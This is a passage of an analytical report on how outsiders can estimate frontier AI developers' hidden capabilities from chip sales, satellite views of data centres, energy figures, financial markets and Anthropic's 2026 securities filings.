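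Sceptics would have to concede part of the argument if rivals' released models kept matching unreleased ones within a few months. Outsiders can best test this when a company announces a result from an internal model, such as a proof of a famous theorem, because they can then measure how long it takes before a model on sale can do something equally hard without help. Company records showing that training usually ended only weeks before release would also support the case, provided they included models that were never released.

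SSI could provide evidence for either side. If its first model is among the world's best, a company will have reached the frontier without outsiders expecting it. But if SSI runs short of money and has to sell an ordinary product, outsiders will have missed very little during its years of silence.

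## The case for inferring capability from chips, buildings and electricity

Safe Superintelligence has kept its research secret for more than two years, but it will struggle to hide the tenfold increase in compute that it expects from Nvidia, because the chips will need a building, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. People who favour physical evidence argue that the same is true of anyone working on AI at the largest scale. The chips have to come from a supplier, and the data centre will appear in satellite photographs and planning files. Outsiders can then estimate how many operations the chips could perform, which puts an upper limit on the compute used to train any model there, announced or not.

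Most of the public work of this kind comes from Epoch AI. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), SemiAnalysis tracks about 5,000 facilities using property records, permits and power use. SemiAnalysis sells the results, so its customers can see more than the public can.

### Counting chips and finding their owners

Counting AI chips starts with the chipmakers' accounts. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue from it every quarter, but it rarely says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales therefore divides revenue by an estimated price. It puts revenue from Hopper, the generation of chips Nvidia launched in 2022, at about $126 billion. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips.

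Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a partial check of Epoch AI's full model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above his Hopper figure and 15% below his Blackwell figure. The Hopper comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch took Huang's figures into account when it chose its price range for those chips.

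Other companies' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't publish how many it has. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays its supplier Broadcom, then divides by the likely price per chip, which is the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

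The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It then compares the result with those companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. Epoch thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

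By the end of 2025 those five companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* found that Google alone held about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that came from its own TPUs. Customs records suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

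These shares don't measure how concentrated frontier capability is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A ranking by ownership would therefore include Oracle, which rents chips to OpenAI, and leave out two of the leading developers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, but these require some knowledge of private rental contracts.

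Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a recent year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also includes memory and the connections between chips, which newer hardware has improved. An outsider who counted only raw computing capacity would therefore underestimate how much more work a company could now give its internal models.

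### Finding the buildings and measuring their cooling

Outsiders can use sales figures to estimate how many chips exist, but not where they are. AI chips are easier to find than ordinary servers because they produce so much heat in so little space. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a non-AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes the heat usually sits on the roof or beside the building.

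Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how researchers start from news, company announcements and databases, then search satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. A rough location can be enough to find a site. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While searching for one of Meta's data centres, they also found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

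Once analysts have found the building, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling-water flow given in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

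To estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment, Epoch divides the cooling figure by a small overhead, because some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another estimate was available, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same comparison data. Errors can be larger if researchers mistake one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

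Permits provide a separate check. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which may list how many there are and the capacity of each. Some applications also include blueprints. But the backup supply can be much smaller than the site's full demand, and some local governments don't put permits online. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch's six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch settled on 147.

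Construction also gives outsiders advance notice, which a test of a finished model can't give. In February 2025 contractors were clearing land for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The first 110,000 or so chips were running by October, so anyone watching the site had about eight months' warning that its owner would gain a great deal of compute.

### From megawatts to operations at Colossus 2

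Once outsiders know a site's power, they can estimate training compute much as they did from technical papers, except that they have to infer the number of chips:

operations = (IT power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' capacity that does useful work. The other physical figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which puts the site's IT power at 946 megawatts. The chips belong to SpaceXAI, the AI business that was called xAI when SpaceX acquired it.

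This estimate relies heavily on SpaceX's own figures in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips drawing 210 megawatts, 110,000 of the newer GB300s drawing 220, and at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400, for a total of about 440,000 chips and 830 megawatts. Epoch adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment, which brings the total to 946 megawatts. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900, so the filing is consistent with the equipment at the site.

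Dividing 946 megawatts by 440,000 chips gives 2.15 kilowatts per chip. Each chip can perform about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use. Suppose that one training run uses the whole site for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation. The length and the utilisation are assumptions, because SpaceXAI has published neither for a run at the site. Then:

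440,000 × (5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

That is nearly 20,000 times the compute that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 in 2020. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input changes the answer in proportion.

| Change to the calculation | Result, in units of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| IT power too high or too low by a factor of 1.4 | 4.3 or 8.4 |
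| 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed | 3.0 |
| Utilisation of 25% or 45% | 4.3 or 7.7 |
| A run of 60 or 180 days | 4.0 or 12.0 |
| Only a third of the chips | 2.0 |

The result would be about 0.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> if every input took its lowest value in the table, and about 22 × 10<sup>27</sup>, more than sixty times as much, if every input took its highest. Neither extreme is likely. The power of the site accounts for only a factor of two in this range. Almost all the rest comes from how the company uses the chips once they are running, which satellite images can't show.

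The hardest input to estimate is each company's share of the chips. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, with Anthropic's use beginning only in June 2026. Epoch notes that the terms of such arrangements are often secret, so outsiders can be fairly confident about the data centre's size without knowing whether Anthropic uses most of it or very little. Its size also doesn't set an upper limit on what any of the three can train, since Anthropic uses data centres elsewhere too.

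The ranking of sites depends on the unit. By November 2026, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power capacity, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But Epoch usually compares compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same 8-bit speed. On that measure, Epoch still put Colossus 2 well ahead, with 1,112,000 to New Carlisle's 818,000.

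Computing power at the largest data centers is growing faster than electrical power as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven months. An observer with only electricity figures would have underestimated the growth in computing at these sites.

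### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

The method is most useful where companies and governments publish less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Satellite images showed three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its roofs had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

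Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, which meant that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts only those three and assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding district. This reduces the estimate of power in use to 170 megawatts.

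The images couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is only 13% of Colossus 2, so the main conclusion holds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the central estimate was 89,000 until a revision on 6 November, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

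Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much power as Horinger but about 14 times as much compute, because its Nvidia chips deliver roughly 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt. If SpaceXAI had filled the same 946 megawatts with Horinger's mix of chips, the 90-day training run would total about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP instead of 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Electricity use is therefore a poor way to compare American and Chinese developers unless outsiders also know which chips each developer has.

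Outsiders can't determine China's total compute from one site, and Horinger may not be the country's largest. Cottier and Bye thought two others, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

### Hiding chips and data centres

All this evidence comes from sites that someone has found. Epoch AI estimates that its data covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. By that estimate, 21% to 70% of the total is at sites it doesn't track. Most of those sites are probably small or obscure, but they would also include any secret ones.

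Estimates of chip sales aren't accurate enough for outsiders to detect one missing site by comparing the chips sold with the chips they can locate. Colossus 2 has about 6% of the IT power at the 96 sites Epoch AI tracks, and so perhaps 3% of the world's total. The usual uncertainty about chip sales could hide a second site of that size. Hiding it on the ground would be much harder, because it would use more electricity than San Diego.

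A developer could make a data centre harder to spot. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a building is in use, but someone has to suspect it first. Amazon wasn't trying very hard to hide in Madison County, so the success of searches like that one is weak evidence of how often they would fail against a developer determined to keep a site secret.

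Spreading the chips across smaller sites may hide them better. Epoch generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 megawatts, so ten sites of 95 megawatts could match the power of Colossus 2 without any being included. Training one model across several sites is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results over long distances, but Google said in 2023 that it had used several data centres to train the largest version of Gemini. A secretive developer could spread out its internal deployment more easily than its training, because when it runs thousands of copies of a finished model, most can work separately.

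Sales records don't show who ends up with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken export-controlled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute, or eight times the capacity of Horinger. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An earlier paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by CNAS (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

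Customs records can help detect chip smuggling. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Inspectors can be fooled, however. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues diverted $2.5 billion worth of equipment to China and used dummy machines to pass audits. C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records and said that its findings almost certainly understated the total.

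ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to check an estimate of China's compute supply against an estimate of demand. One analyst had added up legal shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second estimate came out a day after the first, and its author said it involved much more guesswork.

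Renting chips abroad lets a developer avoid importing them. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia was looking into a Wall Street Journal story that Chinese engineers had flown there with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. A satellite survey might have found the buildings and counted the chips correctly but still attributed the compute to Malaysia.

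The large American companies build their data centres openly, with permits, contractors and lenders. They have less need to hide the buildings because they can keep a model secret inside a known one. Physical evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether an unknown developer could be near the frontier than for judging what a known developer has built.

### What official energy figures leave out

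Governments could report how much electricity each site actually uses, which satellites can't measure, but the figures they publish are rarely detailed enough. In the United States, the standard estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains that the laboratory starts from shipments of computing equipment and makes assumptions about how heavily operators use it. The US Department of Energy's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a 2025 update, presents the resulting electricity use by type of equipment. National totals for servers are useful for planning power stations, but they can't be used to work out what one company is doing. They also aren't a fully independent check on the chip counts, since both rely on estimates of how many chips manufacturers have shipped.

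The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires each data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report annual figures, including its energy and water use. That threshold is low enough to cover a developer that had spread its chips across many 95-megawatt sites. But under the European Commission's detailed 2024 rules, the public gets only aggregated figures, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, where these rules don't apply.

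Even a published meter reading for every site wouldn't show what the electricity was used for. Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours in a year at full power. If its operator reported 6.2, outsiders would know that the site had averaged 75% of full power, but not how much of the electricity went into a 90-day training run or who had ordered the run. They couldn't calculate chip utilisation directly from the reading either, because chips also draw power while they wait for data. Outsiders might learn more from hourly readings, because a long training run tends to draw power steadily, whereas customer demand rises and falls during the day. Operators already have these readings, and a regulator could ask for them without learning anything about how the models work.

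## The case for reading financial markets and company filings

Satellite images can show that a company has a lot of computing power, but not what its staff have learned to do with it. Employees, suppliers, large customers and early investors may know more. If they buy shares because they have good news, or sell because they have bad news, the price moves and everyone can see it. On this view, outsiders can learn something about a secret from share prices without anyone revealing it.

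Companies have a different incentive to be accurate in their filings, because investors can sue over misleading statements. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to publish its accounts and describe its main risks. Until 2026 outsiders learned little about frontier AI from these disclosures, because the leading developers were either private or part of much larger companies. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

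### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

The classic example of learning a secret from prices comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. In the early 1950s, Alchian knew that the United States was developing a hydrogen bomb, but not which metal went into its fuel. A colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook and asked a broker for their share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply while the others had barely moved, and he correctly inferred that the metal was lithium. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND's management quickly made him withdraw.

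The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014) reconstructed the study in *The stock market speaks*, using prices from the Wall Street Journal. He took the event to be Castle Bravo, the first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, on 1 March 1954. He compared four producers with the Dow Jones index. He left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because one metal was too small a part of their business to affect their share prices much.

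| Company | Metal | Return in March 1954 | March return minus the Dow's | Return in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corp. | Lithium | 28.2% | 25.9 points | 461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | 19.6% | 17.3 points | 62% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | 14.7% | 12.4 points | 61% |
| Beryllium Corp. | Beryllium | −5.4% | −7.7 points | 64% |
| Dow Jones index | | 2.3% | | 43% |

Lithium Corp.'s share price had also risen 73% in the two months before the test, from $5.125 to $8.875. Newhard thinks this suggests that someone was trading on inside information.

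The reconstruction supports Alchian's conclusion better than it supports his memory. He recalled the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the memo in January. In Newhard's data, the shares ended December at $5.125 and didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. If Alchian wrote the memo at the very start of January 1954, the shares had risen only 46% from their September low, though they had more than doubled from that low by the end of the month. If he wrote it in late March, newspapers had already reported an enormous hydrogen explosion.

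Lithium wasn't a complete secret. In September 1952, *Popular Science* suggested calling it "the H Bomb metal". Traders may have combined that public guess with signs of growing government demand. That would still be an impressive use of scattered information, but it would not require anyone to have leaked the design. People also retell this story because Alchian was right. If other analysts used the same method and picked the wrong metal, nobody has had much reason to remember them.

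Alchian also had an easier problem than someone studying AI companies. He had a short list of possible answers, and for lithium he had a small company whose profits depended on the answer. An AI company buys much the same chips whether its latest internal model is a breakthrough or a disappointment, so an outsider can't tell which it is from its suppliers' share prices.

### How an event study works

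Newhard's comparison with the Dow is a simple event study, a method for separating the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a price. The central quantity is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the simplest version, the expected return is the market's return over the same period. A more careful version allows for some shares moving more than others. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day the company announces a new model, the market falls by 2% and the shares rise by 1%. The expected return was −3%, so the abnormal return is +4%.

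Whether a 4% move means anything depends on how much the shares move on ordinary days. If their daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a move this large in either direction would happen by chance on about one day in twenty. Over ten days, the standard deviation is √10 times larger, or 6.3%, so a 4% move is unremarkable. Researchers therefore need to know almost exactly when the news reached traders. They know this for a product launch, but not for a secret model whose existence leaks out gradually.

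Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, shows how much a measured return can depend on the starting price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the IPO price of $83, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 2.3%. The abnormal return was apparently about +19%. But the first public trade was at $111.50, and the shares closed 13% below that. Underwriters also commonly price new shares below what the market will pay, so a first-day gain is normal. Neither figure is strong evidence about Anthropic's models. The shares also had no trading history, so nobody could estimate how they normally moved with the market.

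### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates may reflect what investors expect from AI as a whole. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument about transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth or threatens human survival. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which raises the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who doubt they will be alive in ten years also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction raises rates too.

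A textbook formula gives the approximate size of these effects:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2 and investors come to expect yearly growth of 3% instead of 2%, the real rate should rise by two percentage points. A small chance of an extreme outcome has a smaller effect. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a ten-year bond will be worthless to them when it pays out, because they will be either dead or so rich that money no longer matters. The bond's price falls by 10%, which adds about one percentage point a year to its return.

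Uncertainty, by contrast, pushes rates down, because someone who thinks AI might either double their income or cost them their job may save more as a precaution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where faster growth follows. This supports the link between growth and saving, although none of those countries expected anything as extreme as transformative AI.

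*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly took low interest rates as a sign that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within twenty years. But rates can also be low because most investors haven't thought about the question. A few well-informed traders could correct the price of a small company's shares, as they may have done with Lithium Corp., but they would struggle to move the market for US government debt, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars. They might also have to wait many years to be proved right.

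### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether bond investors react to AI news. The paper's latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured changes in US government bond yields. A yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding a bond until it pays out, and it falls when the bond's price rises.

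Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi reassigned the release dates at random within each calendar year and repeated the calculation. At many maturities, the falls around the real dates were unusually large by comparison. They also compared the releases with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. The pattern remained when they left out any one, two or three releases.

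These results suggest that AI news matters to people who trade government debt, but yields fell, while the simple version of the interest-rate argument predicts that good news about AI should raise them. Taking the standard model literally, with γ equal to 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to draw either conclusion from a more capable model.

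Other economists have offered explanations for falling yields that don't assume investors are pessimistic about growth. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which describes joint work with Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that yields can fall because investors expect AI to make the economy grow. Growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Yields could also fall if the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they receive. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

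Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared releases of open-weight and closed models. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. One would expect this if investors thought that closed models would enrich a few owners and open ones would spread the gains, though several of the other explanations might be made to fit too.

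Yields seem to have started moving before the models came out, which is the most interesting detail for studying hidden capability. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts had early access to some of the models. Bond investors may therefore have had information about unreleased models, but they may also have been reacting to rumours and the companies' own publicity. Even if they had real information, they got it only shortly before everyone else did. A government bond yield also reflects the whole economy, so it can't show which company was ahead.

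### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus gives more specific information than a market price. Anthropic published its first prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The amended accounts reveal a good deal about how much computing power the company was buying. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the first half of the year.

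Outsiders can roughly convert that sum into chips. If it all went on renting computing power at $2 an hour per Nvidia H100 equivalent, it would have paid for about 2.2 million H100 equivalents for the whole quarter, twice the capacity of Colossus 2. At $3 an hour, the figure would be 1.5 million. Both prices are assumptions, and some of the money must have gone on other things, but the estimate covers every site Anthropic uses, including any that satellite analysts have missed.

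The amended prospectus also covers future spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this was due within 12 months, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). That is almost 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized expenses, so Anthropic evidently expected to use far more computing power soon. However, about $213.8 billion of the total was conditional or could be cancelled.

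Company accounts don't show how much computing power went to internal models. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and blamed it partly on $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. The loss would have been the same whether the company needed the extra chips to serve customers, train models or run its own research agents.

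The most direct statement about capability in Anthropic's S-1 was in the section on risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes a very long list of them, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are weak evidence by themselves, because lawyers have good reason to mention anything that could go wrong. Changes in the wording between versions of the filing are more informative.

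In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) followed one paragraph through all three versions. The paragraph concerns a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches this threshold when it makes, or expects to make, two years' normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up.

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
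| 26 October | It might not notice a large acceleration in its progress until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build |

Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The day before the last amendment, Anthropic had published a report saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's future research. But someone who followed only the product launch would have missed the statement about future research, which is more important.

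The amendment is the best evidence in favour of reading filings, because in it Anthropic told investors something about its internal progress that it had apparently not announced anywhere else. The company still didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected them to make its research, or when.

### What securities law lets a company leave out

A prospectus must contain the items the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires, and any other material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading readers. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. SEC rules require companies to describe new products in development when these matter to the business. They don't specifically require benchmark scores, training compute or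 a list of internal models.

A company could therefore leave out a stronger internal model if it reasonably believed that the model made little difference to the value of its shares. That would be easy to argue for an experimental model that a few researchers use, and much harder for one that speeds up all the company's research. In cases between these, the company makes the first judgement, and outsiders may never learn that the model exists.

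Once a company has listed its shares, it has more freedom to stay silent. It must publish accounts every quarter and report certain events, such as the departure of its chief executive, within four business days, but finishing a new model isn't one of those events. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule unless it made something else the company said misleading. Companies can also black out terms in the contracts they file if those terms are immaterial and normally kept confidential.

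A false statement to investors can be very expensive, so a specific admission in a filing deserves more trust than a line in a press release. But outsiders can conclude very little when a company discloses nothing about an internal model in its filings.

Filings also cover some companies much better than others. OpenAI has filed for an IPO confidentially and expects to list in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. SEC staff can read a confidential draft, but the company doesn't have to make it public until 15 days before it starts marketing its shares. For now, outsiders can see Anthropic's audited accounts but not those of OpenAI, its closest rival, so they can't calculate how the two compare.

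### Prediction markets and trading by staff

Prediction markets let people bet on an event directly. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A share price, by contrast, also depends on the company's costs, debts and competitors.

Traders have already used these markets to bet on AI companies. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 6 September, prices on the website Polymarket implied an 88.5% chance that Anthropic would list its shares by the end of October and about a 60% chance that it would be worth at least $2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Anthropic listed in mid-November. If $83 a share valued the company at a little over $1.4 trillion, the first day's closing price valued it at less than $1.7 trillion. Two misses about one company don't show that the method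 is unreliable, since an event with an 88.5% chance should fail to happen about one time in nine.

The same markets can react quickly to financial news. When Bloomberg reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, market prices implied that the company's value had fallen by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had been doing less well against competitors.

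Secret capabilities are harder to bet on, because someone has to be able to settle the bet. Traders can bet on whether OpenAI will release a model before March, or what it will score on a public benchmark. If they bet on whether OpenAI already has an internal model a year ahead of its public ones, nobody outside the company can determine who won. The organisers could wait for a later disclosure, but traders would then be betting partly on whether the company would ever make one.

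Employees of the AI companies are the people best placed to make such markets accurate. An engineer may know a release date or a benchmark score weeks early, and even a modest bet can move the price in a small market. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1966 that insider trading also makes stock prices more accurate. But employees who trade their company's shares on important confidential information risk prosecution, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar rule for the prediction markets it regulates. Outsiders who hope to learn from prices are therefore relying partly on conduct that the law discourages.

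Legal share sales by staff are hard to interpret. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Some may have sold because they thought the price was too high, but others probably wanted to buy a house, or didn't want their savings and salary to depend on the same company. Directors and senior executives must report their trades within two business days, but most of the researchers who know what the unreleased models can do don't have to.

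### What prices can't reveal

A price can't reflect what no trader knows. Supporters reply that a secret rarely stays with one person, and that a few people with partial information can be enough to move a price, as the rise in Lithium Corp.'s shares suggests. The method works best when a secret project has to buy something unusual. A company that makes a research breakthrough with chips it already owns has no new supplier who might reveal it. If its staff also keep quiet and don't trade, the price may not move.

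OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence are still private and have no share price, which leaves a serious gap in the market evidence. Other companies' accounts can partly fill it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced Anthropic before its listing through its investors' reports. Amazon had recorded $8 billion of loans that were converting into shares. One investment fund valued its Anthropic holding at $134 million, about 18% of the fund's assets, and had to update the figure every quarter. But quarterly updates are too slow for an event study, and without a market price, a fund manager has to estimate the value, often from the last funding round.

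Owning a large company's shares doesn't solve this problem either. Google's parent, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising, so it has the same drawback that led Newhard to leave out DuPont. A major advance in Google's AI research could raise Alphabet's share price by less than an ordinary surprise in advertising sales would.

Investors care about future profits, even at a company that makes only AI models. A very capable model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell might lower the company's share price, because the model would have been expensive to build and might attract regulators. A modest improvement that halved the cost of serving customers could raise the price. To infer capability from a share price, an outsider has to know how the company plans to make money from the model, and that plan may also be secret.

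### Attribution in the autumn of 2026

Other news also moves prices, and there was a lot of it in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. In its report on the Anthropic listing, the Milwaukee Sun also cited rising interest rates and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial website 24/7 Wall St.

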